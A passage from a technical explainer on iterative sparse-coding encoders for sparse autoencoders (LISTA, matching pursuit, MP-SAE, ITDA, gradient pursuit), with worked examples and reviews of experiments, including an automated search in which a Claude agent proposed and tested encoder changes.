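Each layer now encodes the residual and adds the result to the current code. This also removes the largest matrix, S, which would have 268 million entries per layer with 16,384 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations, while W has 38 million. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the coupled network matched the final accuracy of the unrestricted one, and its intermediate layers were more accurate.

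They then proved that suitable weights make the coupled network converge linearly, which means that its error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each layer. The bound is

‖z⁽ᵗ⁾ − z‖ ≤ sB·exp(−ct) + Cσ,

where B is the largest possible strength, σ bounds the noise, and c and C depend on the dictionary and on s. ISTA also converges linearly, but in general only after its set of active latents has stopped changing. In the example this happens at step 43, after which the distance from 0.9 halves at each step.

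The proof needs s to be small enough, and Melnyk and Neumayer state the condition explicitly. Choose a matrix W with wᵢ · dᵢ = 1 for every latent and the smallest possible worst overlap |wᵢ · dⱼ| between different latents. Call that overlap μ. The guarantee holds if

(2s − 1)μ < 1,

and with the simplest choice of weights the left-hand side is the factor by which the worst-case error shrinks per layer. The thresholds start high enough to block all interference, so no wrong latent ever fires, and they fall as the remaining error falls.

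In the three-atom example μ is 0.707, so the condition holds for one active latent but not for two. If no strength exceeds 1, the thresholds are 0.707, 0.5, 0.354 and so on. For x = d₂, the middle latent takes the values 0.293, 0.5 and 0.646 in the first three layers, while the outer latents stay at zero. The middle latent converges to 1 rather than 0.9, and its error drops below 1% after 14 layers.

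The condition is much harder to meet with a large dictionary. The rank argument used against one-layer encoders also shows that μ can't be smaller than √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For the 16,384 true features of SynthSAEBench in 768 dimensions, that minimum is 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features, fewer than the benchmark's average of 34.

LISTA can work well outside this range. Chen and colleagues tested 16-layer networks on random dictionaries with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions. About 50 latents were active at a time, while the condition allows at most 11. Without noise, the error of the trained coupled network still fell exponentially from layer to layer, and with noise it levelled off at a value related to the noise level. They improved the results by exempting the largest entries in each layer from the threshold, which avoids shrinking values that almost certainly belong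 in the code.

Analytic LISTA uses the theory to compute W from the dictionary D before training, so training only has to find one step size and one threshold per layer. Melnyk and Neumayer report that it performs as well as full LISTA with only 2K trained parameters for K layers. But W stays fixed only if D does, and all of these results assume that D is known. The results also establish that good weights exist without showing that gradient descent will find them.

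### Training LISTA inside a sparse autoencoder

Chen and colleagues trained their networks on pairs of activations and true codes, minimising ‖z⁽ᴷ⁾ − z‖². For a language model, the true codes are unknown, so the natural replacement is the autoencoder's own loss, calculated from the output of the encoder's last layer. Backpropagation then adjusts the dictionary and all the encoder's weights together.

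This changes what the encoder learns. A supervised LISTA network is penalised for activating a wrong latent even if the reconstruction is perfect, but the autoencoder is not. If it may use two latents, it can reconstruct d₂ exactly as 0.707d₁ + 0.707d₃, and the loss does not favour the single correct atom.

In a coupled network, the dictionary D decodes the final code, and every layer after the first also uses it to calculate the residual. An atom can therefore receive a gradient from an activation on which its latent fires in the first layer but is zero in the final code, which can't happen in a one-layer autoencoder. Each update to D also changes which encoder weights suit it best, so the convergence theory no longer applies directly.

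*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduces an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, cites theoretical work suggesting that unrolling can speed up dictionary learning. Another option is to run ISTA to convergence on the current dictionary, train the LISTA encoder to match its codes, and then update the dictionary. That would restore a direct target for the encoder, but training would again require per-sample inference.

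Deep unrolled networks also train better in stages. For supervised LISTA with a fixed dictionary, Melnyk and Neumayer recommend training each new layer alone, then training all the layers so far together at a decreasing learning rate, before adding the next layer.

### An automated search on SynthSAEBench

An AI agent ran the most detailed test of a LISTA encoder in an interpretability dictionary. In 2026, one of SynthSAEBench's developers ran Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model, in a loop to improve sparse autoencoders on the benchmark. In each round Claude proposed a change, wrote the code, trained the autoencoder and reported the result. One training run took about 20 minutes on a single GPU. The developer occasionally added or removed ideas.

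The initial Matryoshka autoencoder had an F1 of 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78. F1 reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, about the same as logistic regression. MCC rose to 0.84. A decoder with 4,096 latents trained directly on the true feature values reached an MCC of only about 0.87, so there was little room for further improvement at that width.

One of the changes was a learned-ISTA step, and Claude had found the 2010 paper on its own. The new encoder first computes an ordinary code, then encodes the residual with the same matrix W and no bias, and adds 0.3 times the result. This is close to a standard encoder followed by one coupled LISTA layer, with W shared between them. Backpropagation through both steps trained the encoder and the dictionary together.

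The other four changes concerned training:

- The number of active latents started high and fell linearly to its target.
- The nested Matryoshka losses no longer sent gradients back to the smaller groups of latents, except from the full-width reconstruction.
- Latents were sorted by how often they fired before the nested losses were applied.
- The loss gave slightly more weight to badly reconstructed activations.

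The LISTA step added a few percentage points, so it accounts for only part of the gain.

Using more than three LISTA correction steps, learning the factor 0.3, or giving each step its own weights increased the variance explained but made the latents match the true features less well. One would expect this if the extra freedom helps the encoder fit the activation with the wrong atoms. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had already warned that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way, after finding that matching pursuit exploits small overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

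Another researcher's Claude agents, working on the same benchmark, reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method called leave-one-out refinement. It takes a finished code and calculates a score for each active latent:

scoreᵢ = dᵢ · (x − Dz) + zᵢ‖dᵢ‖².

The score is the dot product of atom i with the part of x that the other latents leave unexplained. If the score falls below a threshold, the method sets latent i to zero. For the three-atom code after one ISTA step, (0.304, 0.450, 0.304), the scores are 0.389, 0.571 and 0.389. A threshold of 0.5 removes both wrong latents, but the middle latent keeps its value of 0.450. The refinement needs no training and can only remove latents, so it can't recover a feature that the encoder missed.

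An F1 of 0.989 is higher than logistic regression's 0.974, which is possible because the score for one latent depends on which others are active. The two averages may cover different sets of features, so the comparison is only approximate. In both searches, the agents tried many ideas and judged them on the same synthetic model used for the final scores, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model or due to chance. The developer suspected this and planned to test the changes on synthetic models with other properties.

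### Language models

The LISTA step has not yet shown a benefit on language models. With the factor of 0.3 that worked on SynthSAEBench, it appeared to break the autoencoder. With smaller factors, the developer could not distinguish its effect from noise in SAEBench, and estimated that properly testing one such change could easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. The step size may explain part of the failure, since a wide dictionary with strongly overlapping atoms needs small corrections, but nobody has tested this. The researcher who developed leave-one-out refinement had not tried it on SAEBench.

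Other evidence is hard to find. When Vafaii and colleagues reviewed iterative encoders in October 2026, they described LISTA as a general method but named no LISTA-type autoencoder trained on a language model. Several groups have run ISTA or FISTA on already trained dictionaries, but those experiments can't show how a LISTA encoder would affect the atoms an autoencoder learns.

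## Matching pursuit as an encoder

Researchers have tested matching pursuit on real models more than they have tested LISTA. Matching pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. Each step picks the atom that best matches the unexplained part of the activation, then subtracts that atom's contribution. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced the method in signal processing in 1993.

### The algorithm

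With atoms of length 1, the steps are:

1. Set the residual r to x and every entry of the code z to zero. If the decoder has a bias, subtract it from x first.
2. Calculate dᵢ · r for every atom, and pick the atom j with the largest value.
3. Set the coefficient c to dⱼ · r, which makes c·dⱼ the closest multiple of that atom to r.
4. Add c to zⱼ and subtract c·dⱼ from r.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the stopping rule applies.

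The encoder can stop after a fixed number of steps T, which gives the code at most T nonzero entries, or it can stop once the length of the residual r falls below a threshold. With a threshold, activations that are hard to reconstruct use more latents, and the user controls L0 only indirectly.

The classical algorithm compares absolute values in step 2, so a coefficient can be negative. Versions for sparse autoencoders usually compare the signed values, which keeps the code nonnegative.

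Matching pursuit makes the same first pick as TopK with k = 1 and tied weights. The methods differ from the second pick onwards, because TopK ranks dot products with the input x, while matching pursuit recalculates them with the residual r. In LISTA's terms, a matching pursuit step is a coupled layer with W = Dᵀ that keeps only the largest entry of the correction.

### Orthogonal residuals

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen:

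dⱼ · (r − c·dⱼ) = c − c = 0.

Each step reduces the squared length of r by exactly c², by Pythagoras' theorem, so an extra step never increases the reconstruction error. If the atoms span the whole space, the error of the classical algorithm approaches zero as the number of steps grows. This is also true of random atoms, so a falling error is not evidence that the atoms correspond to features.

The residual may not stay orthogonal to atoms chosen earlier. In the three-atom example, let x = 0.5d₁ + d₂ = (1.207, 0.707). Matching pursuit first picks d₂ with coefficient 1.354, leaving a residual of (0.25, −0.25). It then picks d₁ with coefficient 0.25, leaving (0, −0.25). These are the right two atoms, but the code is (0.25, 1.354, 0) instead of (0.5, 1, 0), and the residual now has a dot product of −0.177 with d₂.

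Orthogonal matching pursuit, also from 1993, fixes this by using least squares to recalculate the coefficients of all chosen atoms after each pick. The residual is then orthogonal to every chosen atom, so the method never picks the same atom twice. In the example it returns exactly (0.5, 1, 0). But it has to solve a least-squares problem at every step, and the problem grows with each atom chosen.

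Both methods pick only correct atoms if the overlaps are small enough. Suppose x is a combination of s atoms, the largest coefficient has absolute value a, and no two atoms overlap by more than μ. The atom with the largest coefficient has a dot product of at least a − (s − 1)μa in absolute value, while an absent atom has at most sμa. A present atom therefore wins if

(2s − 1)μ < 1,

which is the condition that also appeared in the theory of LISTA. After the subtraction, the residual still consists of the same s atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step.

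### A perfect reconstruction with a wrong atom

The three-atom example breaks this condition when two features are active. Let x = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (1.354, 0.354). The dot products are 1.354, 1.207 and 0.354, so matching pursuit picks d₁ with coefficient 1.354. This coefficient is too large because it includes interference from d₂. The residual is (0, 0.354), which points along d₃. The second step picks d₃ with coefficient 0.354, leaving a residual of zero.

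| Method | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| True code | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (1.354, 0, 0.354) | 0 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | (1.354, 0, 0.354) | 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 and tied weights | (1.354, 1.207, 0) | 0.979 |
| ISTA with λ = 0.1 | (0.941, 0.441, 0) | 0.012 |

Refitting the coefficients doesn't help here, since the wrong pair already reconstructs x perfectly. TopK picks the right pair, but its error is half the squared length of x. Comparing the two encoders by reconstruction would therefore favor matching pursuit, even though it selected an absent feature.

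ISTA also finds the right pair. The correct strengths add up to 1.5 and matching pursuit's add up to 1.707, so the ‖z‖₁ penalty is lower for the correct code. Matching pursuit can't make this comparison because it never revises its first selection. The same mistake occurs whenever d₁ and d₂ are both active and d₁ is stronger.

### MP-SAE

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced MP-SAE, a sparse autoencoder that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. MP-SAE uses the same dictionary to choose atoms and to reconstruct the activation. Because the encoder has no weights of its own, MP-SAE has about half as many parameters as a standard sparse autoencoder of the same width.

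Training unrolls the steps as layers and minimises the squared reconstruction error. Gradients pass back through the coefficients and subtractions to the dictionary D. The choice of atom has no useful gradient, because a small change in D usually leaves the choice unchanged. Only the chosen atoms therefore receive a gradient. The loss needs no sparsity penalty, since the stopping rule limits the number of latents.

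Every step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on earlier choices, so the code is a nonlinear function of x. MP-SAE can therefore compute latents that no single row of W can. The MP-SAE paper suggests that such features make up some of the activation that standard autoencoders fail to reconstruct. MP-SAE still assumes that x = Dz, so the nonlinearity is only in how the encoder finds z.

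The number of steps can change after training. The first ten steps are the same whether the encoder stops there or continues to twenty, so a longer run only adds to the code. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, MP-SAE's error fell steadily as it used more latents. A TopK autoencoder often got worse when it used many more latents than in training, because its decoder had adapted to sums of exactly k atoms. ReLU autoencoders stopped improving once they had used all the latents that normally fire.

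### The argument from hierarchy

MP-SAE's developers chose matching pursuit because they expected it to suit hierarchical features. They cite research on language models finding that the directions of a general concept and a more specific one tend to be orthogonal, while those of concepts at the same level overlap. They call this conditional orthogonality. Formally, it requires dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever features i and j belong to different levels, with no restriction within a level.

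Suppose, for example, that the "mammal" atom is orthogonal to the "pig" and "horse" atoms, and these two overlap by 0.5. A pig might have the activation

x = 2·mammal + 1·pig,

which gives dot products of 2, 1 and 0.5 with the three atoms. Matching pursuit picks "mammal" at its correct strength of 2, because the lower level does not interfere. It then picks "pig" at strength 1, and nothing is left for "horse". By contrast, TopK with k = 3 would also report a horse at strength 0.5.

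The example works partly because the animal belongs to only one species. If several overlapping features from the same level are active, matching pursuit can assign the wrong strengths or select a wrong atom, as in the two-dimensional example.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same group, cites a supporting theorem that matching pursuit can find the right atoms in a dictionary with large overlaps if those overlaps occur only within small groups of atoms. How far a language model's features meet this condition is unknown.

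### A synthetic tree

*From Flat to Hierarchical* provides the most direct evidence for the argument, using a synthetic tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features are top-level, and three of these have three children each. Exactly one top-level feature is active at a time, with at most one of its children, so each activation contains one or two features, with an average of 1.36. Feature strengths are normally distributed with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25.

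The developers varied the overlap within levels and compared MP-SAE with ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders over ten runs. The other three had a target L0 of 1.36, the true value. MP-SAE had no L0 target, and its encoder ran until the residual's norm fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing.

| Overlap within a level | MP-SAE's result |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.3 | Recovered every atom and every code |
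| 0.6 | Kept the hierarchy but recovered only some of the overlaps |
| 0.9 | Kept the hierarchy but used only one child latent per parent |

The ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption at every level of overlap, with children's atoms tilted towards the parent's. Even without overlap, they understated the parent's strength whenever a child was active. The Matryoshka autoencoder sometimes avoided absorption, but it made siblings' atoms point away from one another, and some of its runs failed altogether.

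### Digits, images and short stories

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders directly on the images instead of on a network's activations, mostly with 1,000 latents and ten active at a time. MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK at every sparsity they tried. With ten active latents, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off.

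MP-SAE's most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes, and the atoms with the largest average strength looked like whole digits. MP-SAE tended to select the whole-digit atoms first. For a zero with an extra stroke inside, the first two atoms gave the overall shape, and later ones refined the outline. Costa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of hierarchy. However, matching pursuit always takes the largest available contribution first, so strong atoms would tend to come early on most data.

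The vision experiments used last-layer activations from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a standard vision transformer. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and was trained for 50 passes over about 1.3 million ImageNet images. MP-SAE explained more variance than the one-layer designs at similar L0 on all four models, which agrees with Vompa's later result on CLIP. The developers trained one autoencoder per setting, so they did not measure how much results varied between runs.

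MP-SAE's developers also measured the overlap between atoms using the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap between any one atom and r others, for a group size r. MP-SAE's dictionaries had higher Babel values than those of the one-layer autoencoders, but the atoms it chose for the same activation overlapped less. The developers take this as evidence of conditional orthogonality.

The second half of that result follows largely from the algorithm. After matching pursuit subtracts an atom, the residual is orthogonal to it, so the next step rarely selects a similar atom. In the three-atom failure, the encoder selected the orthogonal pair d₁ and d₃ when the active features were d₁ and d₂, which overlap by 0.707. Low overlap among the selected atoms is therefore weak evidence about how the model arranges its features.

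Another experiment tested whether latents respond to both images and text. CLIP and similar models map images and captions into a shared space, but standard autoencoders trained on that space mostly learn latents that respond to only one of them. MP-SAE's developers trained autoencoders on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions, with five active latents. They then calculated the share of each latent's average strength that came from images. For the standard autoencoder, most latents had a share near 0 (almost all text) or 1 (almost all images). MP-SAE had many latents in between, on CLIP and on three other models.

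The proposed explanation is that early steps remove whatever distinguishes images from text, leaving a residual that the two share. If so, a one-layer encoder might get much of the same benefit from removing the average difference between images and captions beforehand.

The only language model in the paper was a four-layer network with about one million parameters, trained on the simple children's stories in TinyStories. The developers call these results preliminary. After training with 100 active latents, allowing more continued to reduce MP-SAE's error but sharply increased TopK's. MP-SAE improved beyond 100 latents only after enough training; earlier in training, its error levelled off. The overlaps followed the same pattern as in the vision models. None of these measurements tested whether the latents better detected meaningful properties of the text.

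### The test on Gemma-2-2B

In December 2025, the researcher who later ran the automated search on SynthSAEBench tested MP-SAE on a larger language model. The autoencoders had 32,000 latents and trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 300 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection. The comparison included three MP-SAEs:

| Stopping rule | L0 |
|---|---|
| Residual shorter than 50, at most 300 steps | about 85 |
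| Residual shorter than 30, at most 400 steps | about 265 |
| Fixed number of steps | 85 |

The first two also stopped if the encoder began to pick the same latents again. The baselines were BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with L0 of 85 and 265, trained on the same data.

All the MP-SAEs explained more variance than the baselines at the same L0, and the Matryoshka autoencoders explained the least. The fixed-length MP-SAE did slightly better than the threshold version at an L0 of 85 and trained more than three times faster. Choosing the number of steps separately for each activation therefore did not visibly improve reconstruction.

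The order was reversed for the quality of the latents. Every MP-SAE did clearly worse than the baselines on a collection of more than 140 sparse-probing datasets, whether the probes used one latent or 16. MP-SAE also had much more feature absorption than BatchTopK on SAEBench's measure, while Matryoshka had the least. However, no MP-SAE had any dead latents, even though training included no extra loss to prevent them. The researcher did not test whether this holds for much wider dictionaries.

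The researcher warned that the analysis was not rigorous, and it covered only a few autoencoders on one layer of one model. Still, the gaps were large and consistent across the three MP-SAEs, so noise is an unlikely explanation. The researcher recommended BatchTopK, JumpReLU or Matryoshka autoencoders for practical interpretability work and saw MP-SAE as mainly useful for research on new designs.

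The implementation also differed from the textbook algorithm in not keeping atoms at length 1. Like the developers' own code, it only started them at that length, and they became shorter in the MP-SAEs with L0 of 85. If an atom has length 0.9, subtracting c·dⱼ leaves 19% of its dot product with the residual, so the new residual is not orthogonal to the atom. The error still falls at each step. The researcher could not tell whether the shorter atoms were a harmless way to limit interference or a way to improve reconstruction with worse latents.

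### Reconciling the tree with Gemma

MP-SAE had better reconstruction on every real model. The absorption results conflict, since MP-SAE avoided absorption on the tree but showed more of it than its competitors on Gemma. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The first is superposition. The tree has as many dimensions as features, so a one-layer encoder could in principle read every feature exactly. The one-layer autoencoders failed there because of what they learned in training, and the tree never tested matching pursuit on a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. On Gemma, 32,000 atoms share 2,304 dimensions. The smallest possible value of μ is then about 0.02, so (2s − 1)μ < 1 can hold for at most 25 active latents, far fewer than 85 or 265. Matching pursuit may still choose the right atoms when more latents are active, but it has no guarantee. SynthSAEBench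 combines hierarchies with superposition, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw matching pursuit exploit the overlaps there.

The second difference is the limit on the number of steps. Suppose a pig's activation is mammal + pig, where the two atoms are orthogonal unit vectors. Matching pursuit needs two steps to reconstruct it with these atoms. If the "pig" atom is replaced with the combined direction (mammal + pig)/1.414, the new atom's dot product with the activation is 1.414, compared with 1 for "mammal", so matching pursuit picks the new atom and finishes in one step. The "mammal" latent then does not activate on pigs, which is absorption, and the encoder can use the saved step to reconstruct something else.

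A one-layer encoder can produce the same code, but training has to give the "mammal" row a negative response to pigs. In matching pursuit, the subtraction does this automatically. A stronger encoder could therefore make absorption easier to learn.

On the tree, absorption would have brought little benefit because the encoder could keep taking steps until the residual was almost zero, and the strengths of parents and children varied independently. A combined atom fits only one ratio of the two strengths, so it would leave an error that separate atoms avoid. This explanation fits the fixed-length MP-SAE on Gemma best. For the threshold versions, saving a step reduces the error only when the encoder would otherwise reach its maximum of 300 or 400 steps. No experiment has yet distinguished between the two explanations.

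It is also possible that features in the middle of a language model are not orthogonal across levels. MP-SAE's developers acknowledge that their method may work poorly on flat or entangled features and that greedy selection is not guaranteed to find the best code. They say they designed MP-SAE to study a particular kind of structure and did not intend it to be a better autoencoder in general.

### Dictionaries of stored activations

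*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) keeps the matching pursuit encoder but does not train the dictionary by gradient descent. Each atom is the language model's activation on a particular token in a particular text, rescaled to length 1.

ITDA starts its dictionary with some common activations. For each new activation, it runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps to find a code. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, ITDA adds the activation to the dictionary. A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction. ITDA selects atoms by absolute value, so its coefficients can be negative, although large negative ones are very rare.

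Training an ITDA takes about 1% of the data and time of a standard autoencoder. Leask and colleagues trained ITDAs to their best performance on 1.2 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for the autoencoders in their comparison. On the small Pythia models, ITDA usually recovered more of the language model's loss than ReLU autoencoders and less than TopK. On Gemma-2-2B it did much worse than the available autoencoders.

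The low compute requirement let them cover Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, when the largest model with public autoencoders had 27 billion. Their dictionary for layer 40 of the 70-billion model has 17,939 atoms. They present three hand-picked latents, which respond to the word "How", to expressions of surprise, and to offers of help, especially with homework.

Each atom is labelled with the text and token that produced it. The surprise latent's label is the word "surprising", which matches its behaviour. The homework latent's label is the token "a" in a text about homework help, so it is unclear from the label alone whether the token or its context matters.

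The labels also make dictionaries comparable between models. Two models' activations have no common coordinates, but their dictionaries may contain the same tokens from the same texts. Leask and colleagues measure similarity as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across the two dictionaries. They tested this on five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points by matching each layer in one copy to its most similar layer in another. They matched 88% of layers correctly for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium. The best earlier method, which compares activations by their angles to a fixed set of examples, reached 87% and 78%.

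ITDA also shows that good reconstruction depends little on finding individual features. If activations are sums of many features, each ITDA atom is a mixture of the features active on one token. Matching pursuit can still combine these mixtures well enough to outperform ReLU autoencoders on Pythia. Leask and colleagues report automated interpretability scores comparable to those of autoencoders, but advise strong caution with such benchmarks, which were designed for sparse autoencoders. They do not recommend ITDA as a general replacement where good autoencoders already exist.

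## Gradient pursuit and replacing the encoder after training

MP-SAE and ITDA use matching pursuit while building the dictionary. A simpler option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder, then replace its encoder with a stronger method for finding codes. The dictionary stays the same, so any change in the results comes from inference alone.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind tested this method, which he calls inference-time optimisation, in one part of *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024). The main purpose was to compare dictionaries fairly. If the same method finds the codes for two dictionaries, a poor encoder can't make a good dictionary look bad.

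Some applications need only the atoms. Elsewhere in the same post, Conmy and Nanda steered the language model GPT-2 XL towards angry text by adding a single "anger" atom to its activations. This worked better than the steering vector in which they had found the atom. They used the encoder to help find the atom, but not to steer the model.

### How gradient pursuit works

Smith needed a per-sample method that runs fast on GPUs, and chose gradient pursuit, which Blumensath and Davies published in 2008. It picks atoms as matching pursuit does, then adjusts all the chosen coefficients with a single gradient step, rather than recalculating them by least squares as orthogonal matching pursuit does.

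The code z starts at zero, and each round has five steps:

1. Calculate the residual r = x − Dz.
2. Calculate dᵢ · r for every atom, and add the atom with the largest value to the chosen set.
3. Form a vector g whose entry i is dᵢ · r if atom i is in the chosen set, and zero otherwise.
4. Calculate c = Dg and the step length a = (c · r)/(c · c).
5. Replace z with z + a·g, and set any negative entries to zero.

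The number of rounds equals the target L0. The vector g is the direction in which the squared error falls fastest when only the chosen coefficients may change. Moving the code by a·g changes the reconstruction by a·c, so the new error is

‖r − a·c‖² = ‖r‖² − 2a(c · r) + a²(c · c).

The step length above comes from setting the derivative with respect to a to zero, so gradient pursuit has no learning rate to tune. If step 5 sets a negative entry to zero, that step length is no longer exactly optimal.

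Smith changed the original algorithm in two ways to keep codes nonnegative. Step 2 compares signed dot products instead of absolute values, and step 5 removes negative entries.

The three-atom example shows the difference from matching pursuit. For x = 0.5d₁ + d₂, matching pursuit found the right atoms but stopped at the code (0.25, 1.354, 0). Gradient pursuit continues as follows, with z₃ at zero throughout:

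| Round | z₁ | z₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.354 | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.354 | (0, −0.25) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.177 | (0.125, −0.125) |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.177 | (0, −0.125) |
| 5 | 0.375 | 1.088 | (0.063, −0.063) |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The first two rounds are the same as in matching pursuit. After the first, the residual is orthogonal to d₂, so the gradient for z₂ is zero and only the new coefficient changes. Before the third round, the atoms' dot products with the residual are 0, −0.177 and −0.25. None is positive, so nonnegative matching pursuit can't improve its code. Gradient pursuit uses the −0.177 to lower z₂, which was too large because it included interference from d₁. From then on, the squared error halves each round.

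With a target L0 of 2, gradient pursuit would stop after round 2 with the same code as matching pursuit. The adjustments matter more at realistic targets, such as an L0 of 40, where the first coefficient can change in 39 more rounds.

Smith's code also removes an atom from the chosen set if its coefficient reaches zero, so later rounds can undo an early mistake. This doesn't help when the wrong pair of atoms reconstructs the activation perfectly. For x = d₁ + 0.5d₂, gradient pursuit picks d₁ and d₃, as matching pursuit does, which leaves a residual of zero.

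### Why it suits GPUs

Orthogonal matching pursuit has efficient CPU implementations, including one in the Python library scikit-learn. Most solve the least-squares problem exactly by decomposing a matrix. GPUs and TPUs run this decomposition inefficiently because it is a sequence of small, dependent operations with irregular memory access.

Gradient pursuit uses only large matrix multiplications, which these chips do best. It also gets the gradient without extra computation, because the dot products it uses to pick an atom also make up g. Smith stored the code as a full vector of m numbers, including zeros, because it fitted in memory and dense multiplication was faster than tracking the nonzero entries.

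Speed mattered because the team measured loss recovered, which requires running the language model on the reconstructions. A method that ran only on CPUs would have required moving every activation off the accelerator and back.

### The DeepMind experiment

Smith's main experiment used the neuron activations of a one-layer language model. The team trained several ReLU autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, so that each had a different L0. Smith then discarded the encoders, ran gradient pursuit on each dictionary at a range of target L0 values, and measured the loss recovered.

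At a given L0, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the original encoders, as Smith expected from a more powerful algorithm. The post shows the size of the gain only in graphs. Gradient pursuit did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it can't produce a good reconstruction from just any set of atoms. The team saw similar results at other places in the network and in larger models.

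More surprisingly, when dictionaries were used at a different L0 from the one in training, the dictionary from the autoencoder with an L0 of 99 gave the best results over the whole range. Even with only 20 latents per activation, it recovered more of the loss than a dictionary from an autoencoder trained at that sparsity.

The denser dictionary's advantage might have been specific to gradient pursuit, so Smith repeated the comparison with the original encoders, keeping only the k largest values and setting the rest to zero. The results supported the same conclusion. Smith suggested training autoencoders with more active latents than seems best for interpretability and reducing the number afterwards.

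The post does not explain why the denser dictionary was better. One possible reason is that its atoms received more training, since an atom learns only when its latent fires. In dictionaries of equal size, the average latent fires on about five times as many examples at an L0 of 99 as at an L0 of 20. The weaker sparsity penalty may also lead to less absorption. The experiment tested neither explanation, and loss recovered doesn't measure how well a dictionary's atoms match the model's features.

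The autoencoders were typical of early 2024 in using ReLU with a penalty on ‖z‖₁, which causes shrinkage. Replacing the encoder of a TopK or JumpReLU autoencoder should bring a smaller gain.

### Choosing latents and setting their strengths

An encoder can choose the wrong latents or give the right ones the wrong strengths. A reader commenting on the post suspected that gradient pursuit did not reduce either error much in a way that mattered for interpretation. The reader thought it mostly reproduced what the encoder already computed and gained its advantage from small adjustments to weakly active latents. To test this, the reader proposed setting all activations below a threshold to zero for both methods, and predicted that the advantage would disappear.

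Smith disagreed and described two controls that the team had already run. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both. The first kept the k latents with the largest encoder values and optimised only their strengths for each activation. The second kept the encoder's code but learned a scale afterwards to correct for shrinkage.

The table below compares the four methods on x = d₁ + 0.5d₂. The original encoder uses TopK and tied weights. The second row multiplies the whole code by the best factor for this one activation, which favors that method more than a learned scale would, since a learned scale has to work for all activations.

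| Method | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | (1.354, 1.207, 0) | 0.979 |
| Same code, multiplied by 0.587 | (0.795, 0.709, 0) | 0.025 |
| Same latents, strengths optimised | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Gradient pursuit, two rounds | (1.354, 0, 0.354) | 0 |

Here the encoder chose the right latents and almost all of its error came from their strengths, so gradient pursuit had no advantage once those strengths were optimal. On the language model, gradient pursuit still had an advantage after the strengths were optimised, so the encoder's choice of latents must also have been part of the problem. If the optimisation in the first control was close to exact, no other strengths for the same latents would have closed the gap in squared error.

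But the latents that give better reconstruction need not be the correct ones. In the table, gradient pursuit matches the best error using an atom that isn't present, while the simpler control returns the true code. Smith made the same distinction and said it was hard to tell whether gradient pursuit selected latents that were better for interpretability. The comment gives no figures for either control, so we don't know how much choosing the latents matters relative to sizing them.

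The team did not report running the reader's threshold test. Smith expected it to have little effect because gradient pursuit rarely gives an active latent a small value. Gradient pursuit adds an atom to the code only when no other atom has a larger dot product with the residual. A ReLU latent, by contrast, is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds zero, which a little interference can cause.

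This also complicates comparisons at equal L0. Many of the ReLU encoder's active latents are so weak that they barely affect the reconstruction, but they still count towards L0. Smith warned that this might somewhat bias the results. The first control reduces the problem by keeping only the largest encoder values.

Smith also compared the two methods' values for one latent from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 40. The values were highly correlated where the feature was strongly present, but weak values were barely correlated. This could mean that the methods differ in how they detect weak features or that most weak activations are noise. The team looked at a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference in how interpretable the activations were. They did not run a systematic blind comparison, and without one Smith didn't recommend gradient pursuit as a routine replacement for the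 encoder.

Later work on synthetic data, where the true features are known, is less encouraging. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries from trained autoencoders, but this did not close the gap in recovering features, because the dictionaries were the main problem.

### Refining the encoder's code

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue that many familiar defects of sparse autoencoders arise because a single encoder has to serve every activation. These defects include absorption, dead latents, dense latents (which fire on a large share of all tokens) and feature splitting (where several latents share one concept). They report in their abstract that these defects became significantly milder when inference relied less on the shared encoder.

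They compared three ways of finding codes with the same dictionary:

- **Fully amortized:** the ordinary encoder.
- **Semi-amortized:** the encoder's code, followed by a few ISTA steps for each activation.
- **Non-amortized:** nonnegative sparse coding from scratch for each activation.

Sun and colleagues chose the sparsity penalty λ so that the three methods had similar numbers of active latents. The penalised objective is convex, so with enough steps the second and third methods would reach the same minimum. They differ when inference stops early, because the semi-amortized code still depends on the encoder's initial output.

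Paper Notes' summary, also titled *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, is an unsigned account that lists some of the results. It gives these figures for a TopK autoencoder on Pythia-160M and a JumpReLU autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B:

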